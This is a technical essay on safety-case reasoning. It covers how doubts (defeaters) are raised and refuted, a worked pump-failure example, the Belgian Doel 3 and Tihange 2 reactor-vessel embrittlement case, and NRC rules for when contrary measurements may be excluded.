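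The next step is to investigate. The investigator either dismisses the doubt as unwarranted or sharpens it into a specific counterclaim, and then builds a small argument for or against that counterclaim, with its own evidence. This can end in three ways:

- The doubt is refuted. A supported argument shows that it is false, and the original claim regains its support.
- The doubt is sustained. The claim falls, and the developers have to change the safety case and possibly the system.
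- The developers accept the flaw as a residual risk. They may do this only if they judge it suitably insignificant, and they have to record their justification.

A common way to refute a doubt is to raise a doubt about it, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a second-level defeater. This second doubt needs separate grounds. If a reviewer writes "the cables are not stiff enough" and the designer answers "that is not so", the designer has only restated the original claim. The designer should give evidence against a specific part of the reviewer's argument, such as the assumption that the spare cable was in the same condition as the cables on the bridge.

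A refuted doubt no longer affects the status of the claim, but it can stay in the file as commentary. Later reviewers with the same worry can then see how the developers answered it, and can reopen the doubt if the answer stops being true, as with the rusty spare cable. Developers can also keep a sustained doubt after fixing the problem, but they should add a description of the original flaw because the argument around it has changed.

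### Three pump failures in 400 starts

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that would burst if it lost all cooling. The main cooling fails about once in ten years, and an emergency pump then has to start. One claim in the safety case is that the tank should lose all cooling less than once in 10,000 years, the plant's limit. This follows from a claim that the pump fails less than once in 1,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year). The top claim, that the plant is acceptably safe, depends on the cooling claim and on a separate claim that the tank does not leak. The evidence for the pump is 3,000 starts in the manufacturer's yard without a failure, which by the rule of three is enough for 95% confidence in the claimed failure rate.

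Operators at the plant test the pump by starting it every week, and it has failed three times in 400 starts. A reviewer attaches a doubt to the pump claim: "This pump fails more than once in 1,000 demands." The pump claim, the cooling claim and the top claim immediately lose their support. The claims about the main cooling and leaks keep theirs because neither depends on the pump.

The reviewer supports the doubt with three claims: the failure reports are accurate, the weekly tests are representative of real emergencies, and chance is a poor explanation for the failures. The third claim is based on the expected failure count. At an average of one failure per 1,000 demands, 400 demands would produce 0.4 failures on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.8%.

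A maintenance engineer then suggests that the fault is in a switch that the emergency system bypasses and operators use only for the weekly test. This is a second-level defeater because it casts doubt on the reviewer's assumption that the tests are representative. The next step depends on what the engineer finds.

If the switch failed on all three occasions, the start signal never reached the pump, and the pump has started all 397 times it received one. This refutes the first doubt and restores support for the pump, cooling and top claims.

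If the switch explains only two of the failures, the pump has failed once in 398 real demands. The chance of at least one such failure is 33% even if the claim is true, so the reviewer can no longer argue from these figures that the claim is false. But the remaining failure also weakens the evidence for the claim. Together with the yard tests, the record is one failure in 3,398 starts, which at 95% confidence supports only a failure rate below about 1 in 716. The pump may be as good as claimed, but the evidence doesn't show it, so the claims that depend on this one stay unsupported. Restoring the original confidence would take about 1,350 more starts without a failure. Refuting a doubt about a claim is therefore not always enough to restore the claim's support.

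If the switch worked every time and the pump's bearings had seized, the doubt is sustained and the pump claim is false. At the observed rate of 3 in 400, the tank would lose all cooling about once in 1,333 years, 7.5 times as often as the limit allows. The cooling claim is therefore false too, and the top claim loses one of its two supports. The owners could not plausibly call this an insignificant residual risk. They would need to fix or replace the pump, or add a second one that doesn't share its bearings, and then write a new argument.

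### How strong must a refutation be?

The diagram shows which claims are in doubt, but it records the doubt about the pump only as refuted or not refuted. It does not show whether the engineer's evidence about the switch is an electronic log of every signal or a technician's memory of events two years ago.

How strong a refutation of contrary evidence must be depends on the margin and on what happens if the refutation is wrong. If the refutation has probability c of being right, the average failure rate is c times the rate if it is right plus (1 − c) times the rate if it is wrong. This has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula for a calculation that may be unsound.

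Suppose the pump fails once in 2,000 demands if the switch was to blame, and 3 times in 400 if it wasn't. To keep the average failure rate from exceeding 1 in 1,000, the engineer's confidence c that the switch was to blame must be at least 93%, so being 90% sure isn't enough. If the alternative were a pump that fails once in 10 demands, c would have to be 99.5%. And if the pump failed once in 1,000 demands even when the switch was to blame, the engineer would have to be certain.

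In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) require a justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that all reasonable objections have been answered so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Eliminative argumentation instead counts eliminated doubts, which gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the weight of each piece of evidence to cross a threshold, which assessors may judge informally. For doubts that nobody can resolve, they recommend estimating likelihood and consequences, and recording the decision to accept the risk.

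This gives assessors the right question, but people still have to decide which doubts are credible and where to set the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only for arguments that have already passed the logical test, mainly for less critical systems and for residual doubts. That avoids some of the faults Graydon and Holloway found in numerical confidence, but it leaves the strictest cases to judgement. In the dispute over cracked Belgian reactors, experts with the same test results disagreed in these judgements.

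### Who raises the doubt?

Clarissa treats every step of an argument as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a box that reviewers tick when they are satisfied, because a defeater records the reason for an objection. But an argument nobody has examined can look the same as one that was examined thoroughly and drew no objections.

They recommend that developers deliberately generate doubts and that evaluators add their own. They compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards in a system, and leave the method to a separate document. On the Nimrod, a single written doubt about fuel and hot pipes would have kept the safety case open until someone answered it, but people who regarded every incident as a one-off had no reason to record one.

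Monitoring can raise some doubts automatically. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, start from a fault tree, a diagram that calculates the chance of a dangerous event from the failure rates of components. They rank the components by how much their failure would raise the risk, and engineers choose which ones to monitor. For each of these, they work out the highest failure rate at which the whole system still meets its requirement. They store this limit in a "safety contract" linked to the relevant part of the safety case. If the observed rate exceeds the limit, engineers have to revisit that part. (Developers of self-driving cars use similar thresholds, called safety performance indicators.)

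Jaradat and Punnekkat demonstrate the technique on driverless factory vehicles. They assume that the control system has 0.4 dangerous failures per trillion hours, and calculate that this rate could rise to 3.4 before the vehicle's obstacle detection no longer met its target. No factory will run its vehicles long enough to confirm such a low rate, but a single failure would count strongly against it. The contract also assumes that the control system works in an environment similar to the one its failure rate came from. That comparison was missing for the 787's battery cells.

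Automatic monitoring also detects only failures that someone has already put in the fault tree. If an aircraft's tree had no branch for fuel leaking onto a hot pipe, such a leak would not trigger an alarm.

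## What happened when a test contradicted the Belgian reactor safety cases?

Doel 3 and Tihange 2, two of Belgium's seven nuclear reactors, first supplied power in 1982 and 1983. In March 2014, a test that the regulator had ordered contradicted an assumption in both reactors' safety cases. The operator, Electrabel, shut them down, and they were still shut when the regulator ruled in November 2015.

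The assumption concerned the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel and the hot, pressurised water around it. Bel V, the technical subsidiary of the Belgian regulator, explained in *Quasi-laminar flaw indications* (2015) that nothing in a reactor could limit the accident if the vessel broke. The operator therefore has to show that a break is so unlikely that the rest of the safety case can ignore it.

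### How radiation makes a vessel brittle

Steel normally stretches before it tears, but it can crack suddenly when cold. In a reactor, neutrons from the fuel strike the vessel wall and gradually raise the temperature below which the steel is brittle, an effect called embrittlement. This matters most in an emergency, when pumps may inject cold water into a hot vessel that is still under pressure. The inside of the wall contracts as it cools, which pulls on any crack there just as the steel is losing toughness.

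The standard measure of embrittlement is a temperature called RTNDT, short for "reference temperature for nil-ductility transition". The higher the RTNDT, the warmer the steel has to be to resist cracking. Engineers usually use the Charpy test to estimate how far radiation has raised the RTNDT. The test measures how much energy a small notched bar absorbs when a pendulum breaks it. If a steel absorbs 41 joules at −20°C when new, but has to be at 40°C to absorb that much after irradiation, engineers take the difference of 60°C as the rise in RTNDT.

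They use RTNDT to read the steel's toughness from a standard curve in the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). One version of the curve is:

toughness = 36.5 + 22.8 × e^(0.036 × (T − RTNDT))

T is the temperature of the steel in °C, and toughness is the load the steel can resist at the tip of a crack, measured in MPa√m. At 50°C, a steel with an RTNDT of 0°C has a toughness of about 174. If radiation raises its RTNDT to 50°C, its toughness at the same temperature drops to about 59. But toughness on this curve never drops below 36.5, so if the load on a crack stays below that value, the crack won't start to grow, however high RTNDT rises.

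### Thousands of small cracks

In June 2012, inspectors used ultrasound to look for cracks just under the lining of the Doel 3 vessel. They found no such cracks, but they did find several thousand other flaws in the forged steel rings around the core. In September they found similar but fewer flaws at Tihange 2, which has a vessel of the same design. Both reactors stayed shut while Electrabel wrote a safety case for each.

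The flaws were most likely hydrogen flakes that formed when the vessels were manufactured, according to *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015), by the Belgian regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC). Molten steel can contain dissolved hydrogen. As a large forging cools, the hydrogen collects in segregated zones, which are bands where carbon, phosphorus and other elements have concentrated, and small cracks open there. The flakes at Doel and Tihange lay almost parallel to the surface of the wall, so the main stresses ran along them and did little to pull them open.

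Electrabel still had to allow for the possibility that the steel around the flakes was more brittle than the rest. In the 2012 safety cases, it took the RTNDT that a French formula predicted and added 50°C. Bel V gives the breakdown:

- 11°C in case the segregated zones were less tough from the start.
- 14°C in case the steel at the tip of a flake was less tough than the steel between flakes.
- 17°C because segregated zones contain more of the elements that speed up embrittlement.
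- 8°C as a reserve.

Electrabel had no flaked steel from the vessels to test, and the vessels' surveillance samples came from places far from the segregated zones. Electrabel based the 11°C and 14°C figures on tests of VB395, steel from a shell forged for a French steam generator. The manufacturer had rejected the shell early in 2012 because it was full of flakes. VB395 was similar in chemical composition to the vessels' steel, but the tests used unirradiated samples, and nobody had data on how flaked steel would respond to radiation.

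FANC noted in January 2013 that it was uncertain how representative the tested materials were. After further tests on unirradiated VB395, it accepted the 50°C allowance as conservative and let both reactors restart in May 2013. It required Electrabel to irradiate and test flaked steel before restarting the reactors after their next refuelling. The reactors then ran for about nine months, although nobody had checked the allowance under radiation.

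### The result of March 2014

In February 2014, Electrabel had samples of flaked VB395 irradiated in BR2, a Belgian research reactor, with a neutron dose equal to more than 40 years in a power reactor. The samples became far more brittle than predicted. At a dose of about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, their transition temperature rose about 50°C more than predicted.

The extra 50°C allowed in the safety cases did not cover the 50°C excess, because most of it was for something else. The 11°C and the 14°C covered weaknesses that exist before irradiation. The 17°C covered the richer chemistry of segregated zones, but the engineers had already used the samples' measured chemistry in their prediction. That left only the 8°C reserve, and any margin built into the formula, to cover the excess.

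A second result had already cast doubt on the inspections. To check its ultrasonic method, Electrabel used it to measure the flakes in a block of VB395 from outside, then cut the block open and measured them directly. The method had underestimated the size of many flakes. With a corrected and more sensitive method, the count at Doel 3 rose from 8,062 to 13,047, and the average flake size in the vessel's lower ring rose from 10.1 mm to 17.0 mm. FANC compared the 2012 and 2014 scans at the same settings and saw no sign that the flakes had grown, but it acknowledged that the reactors had run too briefly between scans to settle the question.

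Electrabel reported the embrittlement result to FANC on 25 March 2014 and shut both reactors. Its *Doel 3 Reactor Pressure Vessel Assessment* (2015) describes the shutdown as a precaution, taken because the tests could not confirm that the 50°C value was conservative.

### The search for an explanation

As with the bridge's spare cable, the discrepancy could have come from the measurement, an input to the model, the form of the model, or the extrapolation from the sample to the real structure. Electrabel ran three more irradiations in the BR2 reactor to find the cause.

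| Irradiation | Main samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Flaked VB395 | Far more brittle than predicted |
| April–May 2014 | VB395 again, and unflaked steel from Doel 3 | Same excess in VB395; Doel 3 steel as predicted |
| July–August 2014 | VB395 at lower doses | Excess increased steadily with dose |
| February 2015 | KS02, another flaked steel | As predicted |

The second irradiation made a measurement error unlikely. BR2 delivers in weeks a dose that a power reactor delivers over decades. This might have distorted the result, but the Doel 3 steel and KS02 received similar treatment and behaved normally. An error in the chemistry value was also unlikely, since the engineers had measured it in the zones the samples came from.

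There was good evidence that the formula left something out. Radiation normally makes steel brittle by hardening it, but VB395 had hardened only about as much as predicted, so some additional process seemed to be making it brittle. It was still unclear whether the same process would affect the vessels.

Electrabel's best evidence that flaked steel could behave normally under irradiation was KS02, a forging for the flange of a German reactor vessel. The manufacturer had rejected it in 1971, and German researchers irradiated and tested pieces of it some years later. In 2012, Electrabel said that the flaws in KS02 were voids from the casting, stretched by the forging. In 2014, after searching the archives and examining leftover pieces, it concluded that they were hydrogen flakes. The new diagnosis suited Electrabel, because it made the old results evidence about flaked steel. But the company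 also irradiated a surviving block of KS02, and the new results agreed with the old ones.

Bel V judged that KS02 refuted the idea that flaking always causes extra embrittlement, but not the idea that flaking makes steel susceptible to it when some other condition is also present. Ruling out the second idea would require a steel with the extra embrittlement but no flakes. The top of the VB395 shell was a possible example, because it had no flakes and radiation lowered the stress at which it fractured, as in the flaked part. But its transition temperature had not risen unusually. Bel V concluded that there was probably no link between the flakes and the embrittlement, but that the demonstration had weaknesses.

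Electrabel also argued that the flakes themselves seemed harmless, because after irradiation, samples cracked from the tip of a flake were no more brittle than samples from between the flakes. Bel V found this "poorly convincing" and answered that flakes might form more readily in steel that is already prone to the extra embrittlement. The steel between the flakes would then be just as prone to it, so the comparison would show no difference.

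By 2015, Electrabel had carried out more than 1,500 tests on various steels in several laboratories but still had not found the root cause. It proposed two possible mechanisms: impurities might have gathered around tiny particles in the steel, or a hard constituent called martensite might have lost strength. It thought either could be related to how the shell was made. FANC had also asked the International Review Board, nine specialists from seven countries, to assess the embrittlement question. FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue* (2015), the board's final report, describes manufacturing problems, including an unusual heat treatment and chromium contamination of the melt from a ladle that had previously held stainless steel.

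The Board also reported that heating VB395 at 450°C for 150 hours removed only about 35% of the radiation damage, when the same treatment should remove all of it in ordinary vessel steel. Electrabel had to go up to 610°C to remove the rest. The Board thought this pointed to a mechanism that nobody had identified before. It noted that Electrabel's microscopes couldn't resolve details at the nanometre scale, where radiation damage occurs, and recommended better ones.

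### How the penalty term worked

Electrabel declared VB395 an outlier, meaning that its embrittlement had a different cause from the embrittlement that the model describes. The company could have stopped there and set the result aside. It instead added the excess embrittlement of VB395 to its prediction for the vessels, as though they suffered from the same unknown process. Such an addition is a penalty term, an extra allowance for a contrary result that nobody can explain. The final equation, as FANC gives it, is:

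RTNDT = RTNDT,init + ΔRTNDT,init,segr + ΔRTNDT,RSE-M + ΔRTNDT,VB395 + M

- RTNDT,init is the value for the new steel, from tests on material from the vessel rings.
- ΔRTNDT,init,segr is 10°C, in case the segregated zones were less tough from the start.
- ΔRTNDT,RSE-M is the normal effect of radiation, from a newer French formula based mainly on samples from working reactors. It multiplies a factor for the steel's chemistry by the neutron dose raised to the power 0.59.
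- ΔRTNDT,VB395 is the penalty. Electrabel fitted a curve to the VB395 measurements, subtracted what the French formula predicts for steel of that chemistry, and added the difference to the vessels' figure.
- M is an allowance for uncertainty in the first three terms.

M is twice the combined standard deviation of the French formula, the segregation term and the initial value. The standard deviation is 9.3°C for the French formula and 5°C for the segregation term. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so these two alone give 2 × √(9.3² + 5²), or about 21°C. The uncertainty in the initial value makes M somewhat larger.

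The penalty depends on the dose in the same way as the normal effect. If it were 50°C at the full dose, it would be about 33°C at half the dose and 13°C at a tenth. The new equation included this penalty but dropped the old allowance, which had been 50°C at every dose. It therefore gave a lower RTNDT than the old equation wherever the dose was below about 4 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre at Doel 3, or 4.5 × 10¹⁹ at Tihange 2. Doses were this low deeper in the wall, where the steel in front provides some shielding. Electrabel also assumed a slightly lower final dose than in 2012. A test that had shown a steel to be worse than expected thus led to a better predicted condition for part of the vessel. The third irradiation supports using a smaller penalty at lower doses, because it showed that the excess was smaller there.

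At the end of 40 years, the highest RTNDT, including the penalty and the allowance for uncertainty, came to 115.2°C at Doel 3 and 116.3°C at Tihange 2. Belgium applied an American limit of 132°C for forged vessel rings, below which the operator doesn't have to analyse sudden cooling any further. The margins were therefore 16.8°C and 15.7°C.

Electrabel also decided to keep the emergency cooling water at Doel 3 permanently above 40°C, so that injecting it would put less stress on the vessel wall.

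### Eight experts and a ninth

The International Review Board met in November 2014 and concluded that Electrabel's case was not yet mature enough to judge. FANC agreed and asked for more work. When the Board met again in April 2015, eight of its nine members had no major concerns about the method. They thought VB395 was probably an anomaly and the penalty was probably unnecessary.

The ninth member, whom FANC does not name in the Board's report, objected that the margins might be too small. The flakes were densest where segregation was probably strongest, so the steel there might have been less tough than the tested samples even when it was new. The vessels also contained more phosphorus than VB395 or KS02, which could affect their response to radiation. The member doubted the calculated loads on the flakes too, partly because Electrabel had omitted stresses left in the steel by its manufacture.

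The other eight partly shared the worry about the new steel but called it minor. In KS02, the transition temperatures of the segregated steel and the rest differed by 47°C before any irradiation. The difference was only 6°C in a piece cut from Doel 3 for a nozzle opening, but that piece had no flakes. The eight reasoned that if Electrabel had underestimated this effect, the unnecessary penalty for VB395 would probably offset the error.

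Bel V had a rule against this kind of reasoning, under which too little caution in one step of a safety case "may not be compensated" by too much in another. The rule makes sense in the Belgian case because the penalty is spare only if the vessels are free of the VB395 effect. If they have it, the penalty is needed to account for it and can't also cover weak segregated steel. The Board did consider the possibility that a vessel had both KS02's segregation and VB395's embrittlement, and found that a margin of about 30°C would remain.

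FANC partly agreed with the ninth member. At the end of May 2015, it told Electrabel that the equation wasn't yet acceptable, and a month later Electrabel responded with the 10°C segregation term. Bel V separately estimated the effect at between 0°C and 20°C and also settled on 10°C. One dissenter had helped add 10°C to the predicted RTNDT of both vessels, after a majority had been willing to leave it out. The new term did not resolve the ninth member's other objections, which the Board still recorded in its final report in August.

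### What Bel V and Oak Ridge accepted

Bel V saw arguments that the vessels were likely to be free of the VB395 effect, but said that this claim "does not rely on a sound and well-reasoned demonstration". The Doel 3 steel that had behaved normally came from the nozzle ring and the upper ring around the core, so the results couldn't rule out the effect in the lower ring at Doel 3 or the upper ring at Tihange 2, which had the most flakes. Bel V accepted the safety cases anyway because the equation included the penalty and the loads on the flakes were low.

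Those loads were the main reason so many experts accepted the lack of a root cause. According to FANC, the load on most flakes was below the floor of the toughness curve even with the required safety factor applied, so these flakes would be acceptable at any RTNDT. The Board considered the low loads its most important reason for confidence in the case, but it had no mandate to check them and took Electrabel's figures as given. This was awkward because the ninth member had questioned some of those figures.

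FANC closed part of that gap by hiring Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which repeated the main fracture calculations with its own software. In a simple screening test, Electrabel had found 99.75% of the flaws and groups of flaws harmless, and Oak Ridge found 99.97%. The figures differ mostly because Electrabel had allowed flaws only half as large as the ASME code does. Thirty-seven flaws failed Electrabel's stricter limit, and Oak Ridge found that four failed the code's limit. Electrabel then analysed the failures in more detail and found them all acceptable. Oak Ridge repeated this detailed analysis for one flaw and considered that enough. Of about 18,000 flaws in the two vessels, 11 had loads high enough for RTNDT to matter, and for those it could rise by more than another 80°C.

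Oak Ridge's agreement is good evidence that Electrabel had made no serious error in these calculations, but weaker evidence that the inputs were right. Oak Ridge's task did not include checking the ultrasonic inspections, so if the scans had missed or misjudged a flaw, its calculations could contain the same error. It did not recalculate how far the flakes might grow through repeated loading, though it found Electrabel's method reasonable. It had also done some work for Electrabel's first safety case, which bears on how independent its check was. Oak Ridge said the assumption behind the penalty, that the vessels would embrittle like VB395, was unsubstantiated but very conservative.

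### Could the same steel be representative and an outlier?

In 2013, Electrabel and FANC relied on VB395 to represent the flaked steel in the vessels. By the end of 2015, both called it an outlier. Critics of the restart, including the materials scientist Ilse Tweer, objected to this change.

The objection is strong because the questions about manufacture came after the bad result. Electrabel chose VB395 for the irradiation test before it knew how the steel would behave. Had the steel behaved as predicted, Electrabel would have presented that as confirmation of the 50°C figure, and it is hard to imagine anyone asking what the ladle had held before. The test can't count against the model if a sample is accepted when it agrees with the model and disqualified when it doesn't.

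Electrabel answered that only the steel's embrittlement under radiation was abnormal, and that its properties before irradiation were typical of this kind of steel. Such a distinction can be legitimate. For example, a rusty cable from a bridge may be a good guide to how stiff the steel in the bridge's cables is, even if it is a poor guide to how much of that steel is left. The distinction also explains why Electrabel could keep using VB395 to check its ultrasonic method, which depends on the shape of the flakes and not on radiation damage.

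The distinction was less clear than Electrabel made it sound. One of the Board's reasons for calling VB395 anomalous was its unusually high yield stress (the stress at which steel begins to deform permanently) before irradiation. FANC also changed its reading of the unirradiated tests. In 2013 it had concluded from VB395 that flaking made steel somewhat more brittle and less ductile, but in 2015 it concluded that flakes had no direct effect on toughness. Part of the earlier evidence was the 14°C difference between samples with and without a flake at the crack tip, which Bel V now thought might reflect the unevenness of the material.

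Independent evidence supports the verdict that VB395 was an outlier. Steel from the vessels themselves, including the segregated steel from the nozzle opening, behaved normally in the same research reactor. KS02, which had flakes, also behaved normally. Samples from another part of the VB395 shell stayed within the prediction, and the Board knew of no other forging with such a large difference between two parts. This makes it likely that something was peculiar to VB395. Without a known root cause, though, nobody could check whether the vessels had the same peculiarity, and nobody ever irradiated flaked steel from the vessels.

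Although VB395 was classed as an outlier, Electrabel had not set its result aside. Through the penalty, the result still raised the figure on which the decision rested, so the classification mattered less than one might expect from the argument over it. It did affect the allowance for uncertainty. Electrabel's first version of the equation had included an uncertainty for the penalty, but Bel V preferred to treat the measured excess as an upper bound, which needs no further allowance. This is reasonable if VB395 is an extreme case, but if it is typical, some similar steels will be worse.

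Electrabel assumed a standard deviation of 9.3°C for the VB395 measurements, the same as for the French formula. The excess is the difference between the two, so its standard deviation would be √(9.3² + 9.3²), or about 13°C. Including this uncertainty would raise M by an estimated 12.6°C at most. Both vessels would still pass after an increase of that size, but their margins below the 132°C limit would shrink from 16.8°C to about 4°C at Doel 3 and from 15.7°C to about 3°C at Tihange 2.

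Another weakness of the penalty, which no calculation of this kind can remove, is that it assumes the vessels are at worst as bad as VB395. With only one abnormal steel and no explanation for it, nobody knew whether VB395 was close to the worst case.

### The last years of the reactors

FANC accepted the safety cases in November 2015 and allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old. It ordered Electrabel to scan the vessels again with the improved method at the end of the next fuel cycle, and at least every three years after that. AIB-Vinçotte, the company responsible for reviewing the inspections, wanted the first scan within 18 months of the restart.

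These scans could test the claim that the flakes were not growing, but not the claim about VB395, because ultrasound finds cracks and doesn't measure how brittle the steel around them has become. The surveillance samples in the vessels couldn't test the VB395 claim either, since they contained no flaked steel. Ordinary operation is also a weak test of it, because the vessel stays hot, which keeps the steel far from its brittle range.

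Doel 3 closed permanently in September 2022 and Tihange 2 at the end of January 2023, on the schedule set by Belgium's 2003 nuclear phase-out law.

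## When may contrary measurements be set aside?

Electrabel called VB395 an outlier but did not set its result aside. Engineers accept four main grounds for setting a contrary measurement aside, each of which needs its own proof: the measurement was faulty, the sample was unrepresentative, the conditions were outside those the claim covers, or the cause of the result has since been removed.

### What each ground needs

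Proof of a faulty measurement has to come from something other than the surprising value. In 1998, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explained to reactor owners when they could leave out a chemical analysis of a weld. Copper and nickel make steel more sensitive to radiation, so these analyses affect the predicted embrittlement directly. Wichman, Mitchell and Hiser (1998), in *Generic Letter 92-01 and RPV Integrity Assessment*, accept a recorded deficiency as a reason, such as a duplicate entry, a result nobody can trace, or a note that the sample came from an unusual place. (AI developers need similar records when they discard a failed test run.)

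The NRC's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance on the Alternate Pressurized Thermal Shock Rule* (2018) lists what to check when a Charpy result looks odd. Engineers usually draw a Charpy curve through 8 to 12 tests, but sometimes they have fewer, which makes the curve less certain. Someone may have cut the notches in different directions before and after irradiation. Reactors also contain samples for measuring the steel's strength. If the strength has risen by the usual amount but the Charpy results are out of line, somebody may have mislabelled the Charpy bars or cut them from the wrong steel. That pattern is only a reason to investigate, because VB395 showed it too and a second irradiation confirmed that the result was real.

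If a sample is unrepresentative, the operator has to measure how it differs from the component and show that the difference matters for the property in question. If engineers know the size of the effect, they can correct the result and keep it. In one of Wichman and colleagues' worked examples, the sample weld contained less copper than the vessel weld. The NRC's tables list a sensitivity of 192.5 for the sample weld and 212.2 for the vessel weld, so the engineers multiplied each measured shift in transition temperature by 212.2 ÷ 192.5, or 1.10. A shift of 235°F became 259°F. Excluding the sample would have hidden this larger shift, which is worse for the operator.

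A measurement can be set aside for being taken under conditions outside the claim only if the system will stay outside those conditions. The NRC lets an operator ignore an unexpectedly high shift if it was measured at less than a tenth of the neutron dose at which the operator is assessing the vessel. At least three other results, at three different doses, must remain and agree with the prediction. The later results then show that the early excess did not persist. An operator could not ignore an excess at the highest dose on the same grounds, because the vessel is approaching that dose.

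If the operator claims to have removed the cause, it must show what the cause was, that removing it also removes the effect, and that it will not return. An operator can, for example, heat an embrittled vessel to restore the steel's toughness, after which the old measurements no longer describe the steel. Under the NRC's *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*, the operator must still account for how well the heating worked and for later radiation, and may run the reactor only while the predicted toughness stays within limits. The operator cannot assume the heating succeeded, since the usual treatment removed only about a third of the damage in VB395.

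Being unable to explain a measurement is not an acceptable reason to set it aside, because the unknown cause may also be present in the real system. Wichman and colleagues let owners drop a statistical outlier only if there was also physical evidence that the sample was atypical. Before running the statistical test, owners could not remove values for looking inconsistent with expectations.

The staff also wanted a stricter test than Chauvenet's criterion, an old rule for rejecting odd readings. An engineer using it multiplies the probability of a reading at least that far from the mean by the number of readings, and rejects the reading if the result is below one half. For ten readings, the cutoff is a probability of 5%, so the chance of rejecting at least one is about 40% even when all ten are sound.

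Excluding even a little data can have a large effect. In another of the staff's examples, a fresh review of the chemical analyses raised the estimated copper content of a weld from 0.170% to 0.192% and its nickel from 0.920% to 1.038%, which raised the weld's calculated reference temperature by about 32°F. The staff also noted that some owners had not told the NRC about new information that could change the basis of their licences.

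### The credibility rule for reactor steel

The clearest written rule for setting measurements aside is in the NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.99, Revision 2. The NRC's starting point is a general model that needs no measurements of irradiated steel from the plant:

adjusted RTNDT = initial RTNDT + (chemistry factor × fluence factor) + margin

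The product in brackets is the predicted shift. Engineers look up the chemistry factor in a table, using the copper and nickel content of the steel. The fluence factor depends on the neutron dose. It is 1.0 at a dose of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre and about 0.7 at a third of that. "Margin" here means only the allowance for uncertainty, which the NRC calculates in the same way as Electrabel's M:

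margin = 2 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the initial RTNDT and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the shift. The NRC uses a σ₂ of 28°F (about 16°C) for welds and 17°F (about 9°C) for base metal, which includes plates and forgings. These values come from the scatter of surveillance results around a fitted formula.

The plant's surveillance samples sit in capsules inside the vessel, where they can receive a higher dose than the wall and so give advance warning. Once an operator has at least two sets of results, it may work out the chemistry factor from them instead of using the table, provided the data are credible. The NRC has five criteria:

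- The capsule contains the materials most likely to limit the vessel's life.
- The Charpy results scatter little enough for engineers to read the transition temperature unambiguously.
- The measured shifts normally lie within 28°F of the best-fit line for welds, or 17°F for base metal. If the doses span a factor of 100 or more, the limits double.
- The temperature of the samples during irradiation matches that of the vessel wall to within 25°F.
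- A reference steel in the same capsule, whose behaviour engineers already know, gives a result within its usual range.

Most of these criteria match the ordinary grounds for exclusion. The materials and the temperature determine whether the samples represent the vessel, while the Charpy scatter and the reference steel provide checks on the measurement. The limit on the scatter of the shifts is different because data can fail it without anyone knowing why. In practice, it lets an operator set results aside because they disagree with each other. The NRC does limit the consequences, since shifts too scattered to predict RTNDT may still be credible evidence of how much energy the steel absorbs when warm.

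If the plant's data are credible and give a higher adjusted RTNDT than the table, the NRC says the operator should use them. If credible data give a lower one, the operator may use either. This rule favours caution, but the NRC also lets an operator with credible data halve σ₂, which reduces the margin. In one example from Wichman and colleagues, the plant's data gave almost the same chemistry factor as the table (210.9 against 212.2), but the smaller margin brought the adjusted RTNDT down from about 287°F to 263.6°F. An operator can therefore gain from having its data classed as credible as well as from having them rejected.

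The NRC states in the guide that compliance is not required and that it will accept other methods if they support the findings needed for a licence. But 10 CFR 50.61, the regulation behind the guide, is binding and requires operators to consider information from their own plant, including surveillance results.

### A weld with two awkward results

Take an invented weld with 0.22% copper, 0.20% nickel and an initial RTNDT known to be exactly 0°F. The operator has tested two capsules. The first had a fluence factor of 0.7 and a measured shift of 60°F, and the second had a fluence factor of 1.0 and a shift of 180°F. The NRC's formula for the best fit gives:

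chemistry factor = (0.7 × 60 + 1.0 × 180) ÷ (0.7² + 1.0²) = 222 ÷ 1.49 = 149

| Fluence factor | Measured shift | Shift from the fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60°F | 104°F | −44°F |
| 1.0 | 180°F | 149°F | +31°F |

Both differences exceed 28°F, so the data are not credible and the operator goes back to the table, which gives this weld a chemistry factor of 112. With a margin of 2 × 28 = 56°F, the adjusted RTNDT at the second capsule's dose is 0 + 112 + 56 = 168°F. The NRC intends this figure as a conservative upper bound, but it is 12°F below the shift the operator measured in the same weld at the same dose.

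Suppose the first capsule had performed worse, with a shift of 120°F instead of 60°F. The fitted chemistry factor would be 177, and both measurements would lie within 4°F of the line. The data would be credible, the operator should use them, and the adjusted RTNDT would be 177 + 28 = 205°F. The first capsule's better actual result therefore lowers the prediction by 37°F, because it makes the second capsule's bad result look unreliable.

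The failed scatter test is also weak evidence of a mistake. If each shift varies independently around the true line with a standard deviation of 28°F, about 22% of sound pairs at these two doses would fail the test, and about 5% would be at least as uneven as this one. The chance that a single measurement exceeds the table's prediction by 68°F or more, as the second one did, is less than 1%. The two results are therefore easier to reconcile with each other than the high one is with the table.

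Wichman and colleagues advise an operator that has found its data not credible to check whether the table's value is conservative. In their example, a plate had six measured shifts, several of which were more than 17°F from the fitted line. The staff compared all six with the table's predictions and found that two exceeded them by more than 34°F, twice the standard deviation. They therefore judged the table non-conservative and used the fitted factor of 159.9 instead of the table's 141.8. Because the data were not credible, they also kept the full margin. The result was about 268°F, compared with about 244°F using the table. The NRC's limit for plates was 270°F, so using the non-credible data reduced the distance to the limit from about 26°F to about 2°F.

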